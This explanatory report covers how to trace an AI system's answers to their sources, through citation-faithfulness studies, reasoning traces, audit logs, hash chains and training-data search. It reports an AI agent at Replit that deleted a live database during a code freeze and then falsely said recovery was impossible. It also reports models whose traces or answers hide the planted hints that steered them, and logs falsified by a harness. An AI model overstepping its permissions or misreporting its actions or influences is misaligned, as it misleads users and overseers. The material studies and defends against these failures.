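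### Planting a false source

Wallat and colleagues propose two tests of faithfulness. If someone changes the relevant information in a cited document, the model should change its answer or draw on different evidence. If someone adds an irrelevant document and the answer stays the same, the citations should too.

They ran the test with irrelevant documents on Command-R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to answer from documents and cite them. For each question, the model received five Wikipedia passages. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two of them. The researchers then added the words "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, included it with the others, and asked again. The model gave the same answer and cited the Nixon passage alongside the original two.

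The researchers discarded about a third of all runs because the model no longer produced the original statement. In the rest, the model cited a randomly chosen passage with planted words 12% of the time (116 of 936 runs). When the passage was on a related subject, the rate rose to 57% for passages that the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages that it had cited for another statement.

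The planted words could have turned these passages into genuine evidence. To check, the researchers gave the model each planted passage by itself, and the original statement reappeared in only 14% to 21% of cases, compared with 30% to 43% for passages the model had originally cited. The gap suggests that most planted passages did not contain the claim. But 30% to 43% is also low, which could mean that some of the original citations were unfaithful too, or just that the model's answers vary a lot when its input changes.

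Wallat and colleagues overstate their result when they say that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. The 57% is the share of planted passages that the model cited, and the researchers designed those passages to attract false citations. In the *Rocky* example, the two original citations may have been faithful. The experiment does show that Command-R+ sometimes picks citations by matching words, so a citation from it is weak evidence that it relied on the document. Newer models may do this more or less often.

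Wallat and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, letting a model cite its own memory as a source. This would remove the pressure to attach a document to every sentence, but the model would then have to report correctly when it had answered from memory.

### Whether an unfaithful citation matters

Readers may not need faithful citations to check a claim. If the cited page supports the claim, they can open it and see that, whatever role it played in the model's answer. Lawyers similarly remember a rule and then look up a case to cite for it, which is an accepted practice. If ChatGPT had given Schwartz real decisions that supported his argument, the court would have had little reason to care how the program had found them.

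This reply works well for someone who wants to check a claim, but less well for a deployer who wants to correct an error, because a model that answers from what it learned in training may repeat an outdated tax rate while citing the updated file.

Unfaithful citations may also hide disagreement. A system that chooses an answer before finding sources for it will tend to cite documents that agree with that answer. A reader could check every citation, find them all correct, and never learn that the same search had returned a study with the opposite result. Wallat and colleagues did not measure how often this happens, but the possibility is a reason to check what else the system retrieved if the stakes are high.

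The reply also assumes that the citations are correct, and many are not.

### How often the cited page supports the claim

In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers tested research agents, which run many web searches and write a report with links, using 14 models and 130 research questions. Their software matched each sentence in the reports with its link, opened the page, and checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the specific facts in the sentence. A language model judged topic and support, and the researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of its factual judgements by hand to calibrate it.

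For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic. But the pages supported only between 39% of the claims (GPT-5 Mini) and 77% (Claude Opus 4.5). GPT-5.4 is the clearest example, since nearly all its links worked and 94% of the pages were relevant, but only 48% supported the claim. A reader who clicks a few links and skims the pages would probably be reassured.

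Searching more made the citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were relevant. The researchers suggest that the volume of material overloads the models, which then mix up facts from different pages.

Some of the scoring choices probably make these figures too low. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, although it may have been meant only for the last one. The judge failed claims it was unsure about, as well as claims the page contradicted or did not mention. In the relevance test, the judge saw at most 5,000 characters of a page, and a similar limit in the factual test would have hidden any support further down. These choices seem unlikely to explain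 all of the fall from 79% to 17%, but the percentages are not exact error rates.

In a long document, a reader also needs to know where to look. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,897 questions about 711 PDF documents averaging 41 pages. Each model saw images of the pages and had to give the coordinates of a box around the paragraph, table or figure that supported its answer. To work out which passages were essential, the researchers hid passages one at a time and checked whether a strong model could still answer. A model passed a question only if its answer was right and it had marked either at least 60% of the essential passages or other material that supported the answer.

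GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 out of 100 for its answers but passed 59.0% of the questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest pass rate, 76.0%, with an answer score of 86.1, while the best open model scored 72.3 and passed 22.5%. The answer score is an average grade, not the percentage of right answers, so the gap between it and the pass rate only roughly indicates how often a right answer came with wrong evidence. Slightly misplaced boxes accounted for 1% to 5% of failures. Between 35% and 52% involved the wrong page or the wrong item on the page, and in the rest the answer was wrong.

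Ma and colleagues had dropped any question that a large model could answer without the documents, so knowledge stored in the models' weights probably does not explain most of the right answers. The models seem to have used the right passage and then cited another one. This failure to credit a passage they used differs from post-rationalization, in which a model credits a document it did not use.

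Part of the problem was that the models had to give the location of their evidence as coordinates. In *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026) had six open models answer 719 of the questions and quote their evidence word for word, while separate software found each quotation in the document. When the models gave coordinates, 82% to 97% of their right answers lacked appropriate evidence. When they quoted instead, this fell to between 39% and 65%, and the quality of the answers barely changed. The models could evidently identify their evidence much better in words than in numbers. Extra training in quoting lowered the figure for one small model to 28%.

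Liu and colleagues tested only models with 8 to 31 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for GPT-5.4 or Gemini. But a reader can check a quotation from any model by searching the document for it, without trusting the model or the software.

### Pages that a model read but did not cite

Checking citations one at a time cannot reveal a document that the model read and left out. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked for such omissions in about 14,000 answers that models with web search gave to real users in March and April 2025. It compared the pages in each search log with the pages the answer cited. Perplexity's Sonar models typically visited ten pages and cited five. Google's Gemini models gave no clickable citation in 92% of answers, and no page visits were logged for 34%.

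OpenAI's GPT-4o models appeared to do much better, typically visiting two pages and citing both, though 7% of their citations pointed to pages missing from the log. Strauss and colleagues suspect that the log mostly listed pages the answer went on to cite, which would make the match look nearly perfect whatever the model had read.

The paper describes the uncited pages as exploitation of people who publish on the web. That assumes the model used every page in the log, and some may have contributed nothing. The narrower finding still matters to an investigator, because the citations leave out some of what was in the model's prompt, and an error may have come from an uncited page. Different models answering the same question added between 0.19 and 0.45 citations for each additional page visited, so how much a product cites seems to be largely a design choice. The products date from early 2025,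 and the percentages may be quite different now.

### When reading and recall produce the same text

Even a complete list of the pages in the prompt would not show which ones the model used. If a page was also in the training data, the model could write the same sentence by reading the page or by recalling it. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, point out that comparing the answer with the page cannot tell these cases apart, because the match is equally good in both. The problem is common, since RAG systems often search public sites that developers also use for training, such as Wikipedia.

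They looked for a difference inside the model. They gave nine open models 250 Wikipedia passages, half from before March 2017, which they treated as part of the training data, and half from after February 2018, which they treated as new to the models. They ran each model with the passage and without it, and recorded its activations both times. For each layer $\ell$ that they selected, they calculated

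$$\mathrm{LTS}_\ell = \langle h_\ell^{c} - h_\ell^{0},\, v_\ell \rangle$$

where $h_\ell^{c}$ is the list of activations with the passage and $h_\ell^{0}$ the list without it. The difference shows how the passage changed the model's internal state. The direction $v_\ell$ is the one along which these changes varied most, and the angle brackets (an inner product) reduce the change to a single number, its size in that direction. A simple classifier then used the numbers from several layers to predict whether the passage was one of the old ones.

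The classifier's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen old passage higher than a randomly chosen new one, was between 0.71 and 0.95, depending on the model. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Standard methods, which use the probability the model assigns to the passage's text, reached only 0.55 to 0.60. Information about the output text changed the classifier's AUC by less than 0.01 on average, so nearly all the useful signal came from inside the model.

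Yu and colleagues stress that the classifier does not establish the source of any single answer. It predicts whether the model saw a passage in training, but a model can still read from a passage it has seen before, or recall a fact from elsewhere when the passage is new. Even an AUC of 1 would therefore not show whether the model had used the document or its memory.

It is also unclear what the classifier detects. On another Wikipedia benchmark, it did no better than chance (0.48 to 0.55). Yu and colleagues attribute this to how the benchmark separates seen from unseen text, which they say depends on where the text came from. But they say a collection of books is divided that way too, and the classifier reached 0.84 to 0.97 on it. The dates also raise doubts, because the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models came out in 2024 and their developers may well have trained them on Wikipedia pages from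 after February 2018. If so, the classifier might be picking up some other difference between older and newer passages. Topic alone does not explain the results, because matching the passages by topic changed them by at most 0.06 on the three models the researchers checked.

An organisation can more easily tell whether an answer came from the prompt or from training if it uses documents that the model cannot have seen before. If the model gives the right rent from an unpublished lease, it almost certainly took the figure from the prompt. The model may already have seen public law and medical guidance in training, but a tester can change a figure in a copy of the document and see whether the answer changes with it. The result is informative but not conclusive, because a model might follow the document when it conflicts with memory and still not need it when the two agree.

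### Whether a reasoning trace mentions what influenced the answer

A reasoning trace seems to offer more evidence than a citation, because it presents steps towards the answer as well as any documents involved. Researchers usually test its faithfulness by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours one option, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint is presumably the source of the change, and the researchers check whether the trace mentions it.

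Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints included the professor's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, and an answer key obtained without authorization. When a hint changed the answer, the trace acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Earlier tests by Anthropic researchers had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

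The final answer usually reveals less than the reasoning trace. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched both for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had chosen the wrong option that the hint favoured.

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| **Trace mentions the hint** | 3,402 (32.4%) | 5,820 (55.4%) |
| **Trace does not mention it** | 48 (0.5%) | 1,236 (11.8%) |

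In 55.4% of cases, then, someone with only the answer would have missed an influence that the trace mentioned. The figure ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest rate of acknowledgement in *Lie to Me*, but in 92.5% of its cases here, the hint appeared in the trace and not in the answer. How transparent a model like this appears therefore depends on whether the organisation kept the traces or only the answers.

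Many of these omissions are less worrying than they sound, because the answer was a single letter, which left no room to mention anything else. On a question about press freedom, for example, GPT-OSS-120B's trace referred to the unauthorized answer key, but its whole answer was "B".

Other answers gave reasons that did not appear in the trace. One hint favoured the claim that diabetic patients are less likely to develop mineral crusts on a urinary catheter. DeepSeek-R1's trace included the observation that medical knowledge supported a different option, but its answer was the hinted one. The answer attributed the lower risk to the patients' more dilute urine, a mechanism that appeared nowhere in the trace. A reader of the answer would have seen a plausible medical explanation for a choice that the hint had determined.

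### How far the measured rate depends on the test

The 55.4% figure comes from a crude scoring method. Young counted a text as acknowledging a hint if it contained a word such as "professor", "source" or "evaluation". This misses paraphrases and can count words unrelated to the hint. Young's rule for including cases, as stated, would also include those where the model would have chosen the same wrong option without the hint.

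Other scoring methods give different results. In *Lie to Me*, Young describes a comparison of three methods on the same 10,276 cases, in which overall rates of acknowledgement differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Elsewhere, Young puts the largest shift from the choice of method at 30 points. For hints about a professor, agreement between methods was sometimes barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.06, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement).

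The measured rate of faithfulness depends on how the traces are scored. For the professor hints, a language model judged only 53.9% of traces faithful, one of the lowest rates for any hint, while a keyword search found that just 2.4% of cases failed to mention the professor in either text. A keyword search cannot distinguish a trace that only mentions that a professor favours C from one that gives this as the reason the model chose C. Comparisons between models or hints within one study are therefore more reliable than the absolute rate, or than comparisons between studies that score differently.

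How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Young cites work by Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If this pattern holds generally, tests with misleading hints overstate how often a trace will mention the ordinary sources that an auditor asks about, because a good document in a RAG system is more like a helpful hint than a harmful one. The tests also don't measure the opposite error, in which a trace attributes the answer to something that had no effect, because they count only cases where the model followed the hint.

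### Information that arrives through tools

Retrieved documents often reach a model through a tool call, while most planted hints are in the user's message. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference matters by giving 15 open models cues about a user's preferences. In one scenario, about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the cue revealed whether the user was liberal or conservative. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result. It either summarized the preference directly or consisted of raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it.

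Among answers that followed the preference, Gema and colleagues counted how often the trace included a stated decision to tailor the answer to it, not just a mention of it. These statements were less common on all 15 models when the cue came through a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. On every model, such statements were also less common with raw material than with a summary.

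Telling the models to attribute information to its source did not reliably help. The researchers measured how often an answer followed a cue with no statement of the source in the trace. This was 3 to 21 points more common for cues from tools than for cues in the user's message. The instruction narrowed this gap on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because the traces disclosed cues in the user's message less often.

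Here too, the rates depended on the judge. A second judge model found more acknowledgement than the first for every model, but it reproduced the main differences. The cues concerned preferences, so the figures may not hold for factual material such as a statute or a price list. The direction of the result is still discouraging for an auditor, who would need the trace to mention retrieved material.

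Gema and colleagues also tested whether a trace helps another model monitor the conversation. With the trace, GPT-5.6-Luna detected when an answer had followed a preference with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.73. Compared with using only the conversation and the answer, the trace improved AUC by 0.010 to 0.019 for cues in the user's message and had no detectable benefit for cues from tools. The older GPT-4o-mini improved slightly more, by 0.020 to 0.027, in every condition. A trace can therefore add evidence, but in this test it added little to what a capable monitor could infer from the conversation and answer.

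All three studies of traces used open models, whose full reasoning text researchers can read. Young notes that proprietary models such as Claude and Gemini expose their reasoning in different ways and with varying amounts of processing. A deployer may receive only a summary, which is itself generated text. If the summary doesn't mention a document, the deployer cannot tell whether the trace did.

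## What logs can and cannot reconstruct

A deployer can use a log to find out which documents were in a prompt, without relying on the model's citations or reasoning. The surrounding software can record each page when adding it to the prompt, before the model starts its answer, so any source report the model generates later does not change the log entry.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin had only an AI model's account of whether his deleted data could be recovered, and that account was wrong. Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing an AI agent (a model that can take actions through software) from the company Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database covering more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, during a freeze that should have prevented any changes. The agent then wrote that Replit's rollback function would not restore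 the data, but the rollback worked. In a post quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin wrote that the agent had described recovery as impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database.

Most of this account comes from Lemkin's posts, although Replit's chief executive publicly confirmed the deletion. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation said rollback reversed database changes, though the passage was about the development environment and the agent had deleted live data. There is no sign that the agent checked which versions still existed before it answered. A list that Replit's software wrote as it saved each version would have been much better evidence than anything the agent generated.

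### What a log needs to contain

To reconstruct a single answer, an investigator needs several kinds of information, and each answers a different question.

| What the log records | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Time of the request | Which rules, prices or guidance were in force? |
| Exact model version | Which model produced the answer, and has the provider replaced it since? |
| System prompt (the standing instructions) | What had the provider or deployer instructed the model to do? |
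| User's input, with earlier turns and uploaded files | What did the user ask, and did the error start there? |
| Retrieved passages, with their versions | What text did the search software supply, as it read that day? |
| Tool calls and their results | What did the system look up or calculate, and what came back? |
| Sampling settings | How much randomness was there in the choice of words? |
| Output | What did the model write? |
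| Human edits, with names and times | What did people change before the text went out? |

The retrieved passages are the most important thing to log for tracing a statement to a source in the model's context. The log needs the passage itself or a pointer to an archived copy, not just a file name or web address, because someone may edit the file or page later. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a practitioner's guide, recommends saving the whole prompt just before the software sends it to the model, because its parts aren't all in one place until then.

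If storage is short, the guide suggests saving full copies of whatever would be hardest to recreate, such as search results, and a *hash* of everything. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a text, and in practice any change to the text changes the hash. If someone later produces a document, its hash can confirm that it is the one the model received, but no one can recover a lost document from its hash.

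Logs need to record the model's output and the human edits separately. If an organisation keeps only the final text, nobody can tell whether an error came from the model or from an employee. This is one of the complaints about Axon's Draft One, a product that drafts police reports.

A deployer often can't fill in every row, because the provider of a finished product may not disclose its system prompt or the exact model version.

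A complete log shows which documents were in the model's context, but not which of them the model used. An investigator can therefore rule out a document as a context source if it isn't in the log. The log contains nothing about training sources.

### An invented example: one wrong letter

Suppose a benefits office uses a RAG system to draft letters, and sends 12,000 of them between April and June. (The office and figures are invented.) In July, a claimant complains about her letter of 3 April, which gives the monthly income limit as £1,450, although the limit had risen to £1,520 on 1 April.

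The log entry for her letter shows that the search software had supplied a passage from the previous year's guidance, which somebody had forgotten to remove from the collection. The office searches the log for every prompt that contained the same version of that passage and finds 480 letters. At five minutes each, staff can read them in 40 hours. Of these letters, 310 state the old limit, and 55 tell the claimant their income is too high without stating any limit. The other 115 do not depend on the limit. The office therefore has 365 letters to correct or reconsider.

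Without a log, the office would probably start by searching its letters for "1,450". This search finds 270 of the 310 letters that state the old limit, because the other 40 give it as a yearly figure, £17,400. It also returns letters in which £1,450 is somebody's rent. If someone thinks to search for the yearly figure too, the office finds all 310, but it still misses the 55 letters that contain no figure. The people who received those 55 letters are the least likely to complain, since they have no number to check.

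To find the affected letters, staff would have to read all 12,000, which would take 1,000 hours. They might be able to use the case files to skip letters unrelated to income, but that could still leave several thousand. A random sample of 300 would contain about nine affected letters, enough to show that the complaint was not a one-off, but it would not identify the other 356.

The log helps this much only because the error came from a retrieved passage. The model may also have learned the old limit in training and written it in letters whose prompts never contained the old guidance, so the office should search the remaining 11,520 letters for the old figures as well. If the claimant's prompt had contained both the old and the new guidance, the log would show both, but not why the model wrote the old figure.

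### Detecting later changes to a log

The benefits office controls the log and has an interest in how many wrong letters the log reveals, so an outsider may reasonably ask whether anyone has altered it since April.

A common safeguard is a *hash chain*. Let $r_i$ be the $i$-th entry in the log and $H$ a function that computes hashes. The software stores with each entry the value

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i)$$

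where $h_{i-1}$ is the hash stored with the previous entry, and $h_0$ is a fixed starting value. Each hash therefore depends on every entry up to that point. Suppose the log has three entries and somebody edits $r_2$. Anyone who recomputes the chain will get a different $h_2$, and so a different $h_3$, and will see that the stored hashes no longer match.

This catches a careless edit, but not one by somebody who controls the whole log. That person can change $r_2$, recompute $h_2$ and $h_3$, and replace the stored values, leaving no mismatches in the chain. An outsider who already holds the original $h_3$ can detect this. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what agents may do, therefore lets operators export the latest hash and store it where they cannot alter it.

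Someone could also delete entries from the end of the log. *BioFirewall* (2026) points out that the first part of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a log with its last entries deleted looks just like one that never had them. The outsider can guard against this by keeping the number of entries along with the latest hash. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source logging package that relies on an outside witness of this kind, and notes that a witness run by the vendor gives the vendor's customers no proof.

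An outside copy protects the log only from the moment the outsider receives it. If the office sends the latest hash every evening, someone could still rewrite that afternoon's entries before the hash goes out.

### Entries that were missing or false from the start

A hash chain also cannot show that the software recorded everything or that its records are true. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another design for tamper-evident logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

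Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that sealing a log cannot make up for missing entries. Suppose a company claims that a person approved every email its agent sent. In one history, the agent sent two emails, both with approval. In another, it also sent a third without approval and left it out of its log. The log is identical in both histories, so nobody who reads only the log can soundly confirm the claim. Signing or chaining the entries doesn't help, because the third email was never logged.

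The claim that an agent sent no unapproved emails takes less evidence to disprove than to confirm. To disprove it, an auditor needs only one email that certainly came from the agent and a complete list of approvals that does not include it. Confirming it requires an independent record that would show any unapproved email, such as the log of a mail gateway that every message must pass through. In a case that Zhao constructed for teaching, a signed log passes every check and lists three emails, but the gateway shows four. The auditor can't conclude that the agent sent the fourth, because a person could have used the same account.

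Zhao also warns against treating a gap in the records as proof of a violation. If a storage failure destroyed the approvals for one hour, an email sent in that hour may or may not have been approved. The benefits office should be equally careful not to treat a gap as evidence that nothing went wrong. If its retrieval log is empty for one working day, the roughly 190 letters from that day are unresolved, and staff will have to read them.

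*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a hash chain on coding-agent records that were false from the start. The software that runs a coding agent, called a harness, passes messages between the model and its tools and usually writes the log as well. The researchers added a hash chain to one harness and made the harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

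Records can also be incomplete when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Replies also disappeared when a call contained an argument that SWE-agent rejected. Replies were lost for one or both of these reasons in 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5, and the records gave no sign that anything was missing. Dai and colleagues examined 365 unaltered records from five harnesses and found 33 that would have misled a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

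Careful reading did not reliably reveal which records had been altered. The researchers changed each record in one place, then gave the altered and original versions to models and to people. The best model detected 49% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Human readers, deciding by a majority of three, detected 37% and wrongly flagged 10%. Some logs are also too long for anyone to read properly. Zorz quotes the logging package's author on a July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, in which an autonomous agent took about 17,600 actions over five days. At one action per minute, reading them would take twelve days without a break.

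A second record that the harness could not alter worked much better. Dai and colleagues had separate software log all traffic between the harness and the model, the programs the agent ran, and the files it changed. A mechanical comparison of this log with the harness's own record, under rules fixed beforehand, found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

The independent record also has to capture information before it can be altered. In one test, the harness changed a failing result to a passing one before either the model or the harness's record received it, so the log of model traffic contained the same false result. The separate log of programs had recorded the failure, and it exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. In a RAG system, the document store could similarly keep its own record of every passage it sends out. If that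 record differs from the drafting software's record of what went into a letter, the office knows there is a problem.

The tasks in this study took at most seven minutes, so it is unclear how well the method works for agents that run for days. The method is also not yet normal practice. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. They relied on a language model to read the source code, but a second model from another company also found none.

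### Why running the model again cannot replace a log

An organisation without a log cannot reliably recover what happened by giving the system the same request again. The most basic reason is that the system has often changed in the meantime. The provider may have replaced the model, or the organisation may have corrected its guidance, so that the search now returns different passages. Without a log, the organisation may not even know what the original prompt contained.

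Randomness is another obstacle, because the software usually picks each token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer.

Rerunning a logged prompt often doesn't reproduce the original answer, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports giving the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", and the answers diverged further after that.

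The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is lost when it is added to such a large number, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. A provider's server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which it adds numbers. The resulting differences are usually tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then continues from that token. The answer a user gets can therefore depend on how busy the server was, which the user cannot see or control.

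Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. This made the system slower. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds before the change and 55 after it, which further work reduced to 42. An organisation that runs its own model could accept the slower speed, but one that uses a provider's online service depends on the provider to accept it. Results may also differ between types of hardware and versions of the software.

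A single rerun is therefore weak evidence either way. If the benefits office resubmits the claimant's case and gets the correct limit, the original letter may still have been wrong. If it gets the wrong limit again, the office learns only that the system can make this error.

Many reruns can be more useful. Suppose the office restores the original prompt and runs it 100 times with the old guidance and 100 times without it. If the old limit appears in 90 letters with the guidance and 2 without it, the guidance very probably made the error likely. This doesn't strictly prove what happened in the claimant's case, but the log alone shows only that the passage was present. The office can run this test only if it has saved the prompt.

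### Records held by other companies

One answer may depend on software from several companies. Many systems connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI applications to request data or actions from outside services. *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* (Duraphe, September 2026) argues that MCP gives organisations better control over what their agents can reach, but has no built-in standards for logging or tracing. Tracing means attaching a shared identifier to every step of a task, so that investigators can match records from different systems.

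The July 2026 version of the protocol partly fixes this. According to the announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), it sets standard names for the fields that carry trace identifiers, so that a tool call can be followed from the application through the MCP server to any further services. But it also begins to phase out the protocol's own logging feature, which will keep working for at least a year. It directs developers instead to OpenTelemetry, a general standard for recording what software does. According to Darinor's guide, OpenTelemetry's format for individual model calls is settled enough to use, but its fields for identifying agents and for handoffs between them are still experimental.

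The new version also drops the session identifier that could link a series of requests. Developers can create their own identifiers, but each company decides what to record. If the benefits office got its guidance from another company's MCP server, a trace identifier might lead it to the right request, but the office would still need that company to have saved the text it sent.

The model's provider may have a copy of the prompt and the answer, but usually not for long. By default, OpenAI keeps its misuse-detection logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Some of its services store conversations until the customer deletes them, and approved customers can arrange zero retention on eligible services. OpenAI warns that data sent to an MCP server falls under that server's own retention policy.

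Google's *Abuse monitoring* gives a retention period of 55 days for its Gemini API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. Anthropic's *API and data retention* states that the company does not keep prompts and outputs by default, except for its most capable models, for which it keeps them for 30 days. In *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic promises to delete them within 30 days. A deployer planning for an audit should assume the shorter period. Anthropic keeps content flagged by its safety systems for up to two years, but a letter with an ordinary mistake is unlikely to be flagged.

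The benefits office's claimant complained roughly three months after her letter, so all of these default periods would have passed. A provider's copy is useful when someone notices an error quickly. Dai and colleagues, for example, retrieved the provider's copies of 708 model calls and found that every one matched their independent log exactly. For later complaints, the deployer needs its own records.

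Organisations whose employees use a chat product are often better placed. Anthropic keeps data from its plans for large organisations indefinitely unless the customer sets a limit. It permanently deletes data older than that limit, so a customer that later chooses a longer one cannot recover what was deleted. OpenAI lets business and education customers export logs from their ChatGPT workspaces.

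### The privacy cost of keeping logs

Logs of conversations with a model can contain medical details, passwords and other information that people would not want anyone to keep. *The New York Times* and other publishers, which are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, wanted ChatGPT's outputs as evidence. In 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ordered OpenAI to keep "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", as quoted in its *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI therefore had to keep conversations that users had chosen to delete, even though those users had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

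OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, according to its *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). But MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reported that OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

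The publishers also obtained an order for 20 million conversations, which OpenAI had sampled at random from December 2022 to November 2024. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reported that OpenAI was complying while it appealed, and that the sample excluded business customers. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) objected that people trust the company with sensitive conversations and files. OpenAI also has an interest in withholding evidence that might help its opponents, but the objection is still serious. As the order shows, a company that keeps logs does not fully control who will read them or why.

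One option is to keep detailed records only where the stakes justify them. *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* (Neely, 2026) argues that a chat log is enough for an agent that books meetings, but that an organisation needs a proper record once an agent spends money, makes commitments or advises customers. This seems a reasonable rule of thumb, though some uses that look harmless turn out to matter later. Since June 2026, Anthropic has required 30-day retention for its most capable models, even for customers who had arranged for no retention, because some attacks can be detected only by looking across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* adds that no employee can read the retained conversations by default, and that the company logs all access.

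An organisation can also design a log that lets it delete personal data and keep the rest. In the *aiAuthZ* system, the hash chain covers fingerprints of the content instead of the encrypted content, so the operator can erase the content after a set period and an auditor can still verify that nobody has changed the remaining record. The package that Zorz describes never stores the full details of an agent's actions, only hashes and summaries with recognisable personal data removed. This protects privacy better, but an investigator may be unable to find out what a tool returned.

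The benefits office could keep different fields for different lengths of time. A small table linking each letter's reference number to the passages and versions in its prompt would contain little personal information, so the office could keep it for years, along with the guidance itself. It could delete the full prompts and unedited drafts after a few months. If a complaint arrived two years later, the office could still find the 480 letters that might contain the same error. But it could no longer rerun the original prompts or tell whether the model or an employee had introduced a mistake.

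## Tracing a claim back to training data

If the old income limit appears nowhere in a claimant's prompt, the benefits office can conclude that the model probably supplied the figure from parametric knowledge. The office can learn nothing more from its own records. Any remaining evidence is in the model's weights and in the training data, if the developer kept it.

Researchers have tried to trace a model's claims back to training data by searching the data for the model's words, estimating how much each document affected the answer, or training the model to name its sources. Each method needs access that a deployer rarely has, and the methods' results mean different things.

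### Searching for the same words

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches a model's training data for phrases from the model's output. It works on three OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data. The data for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

Reading all of this for every answer would take too long, so the researchers built an index in advance. It lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow it. To find the longest match for a passage beginning "the Space Needle was built for", the software finds where the passage would fall in the index and compares it with the entries on either side. It does this from every starting point in the answer in parallel, then drops any match that lies inside a longer one.

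Most of these matches are ordinary phrases not worth tracing. The tool multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, which tend to be long or unusual. It keeps about one match for every 20 tokens of the answer. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks the documents by the words they share with the whole conversation. The search took 4.46 seconds per answer on 98 conversations with answers averaging 458 tokens.

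Liu and colleagues give three examples. In the first, the model's statement that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair" appears word for word in the training data, and the user can open the original web page to judge whether it is reliable. In the second, a story in the style of Tolkien contains the phrase "I'm going on an adventure", which the tool finds in fan fiction about hobbits. In the third, the model solves a competition problem, and a calculation in its solution that gives 210 appears word for word in the data from a late stage of training.

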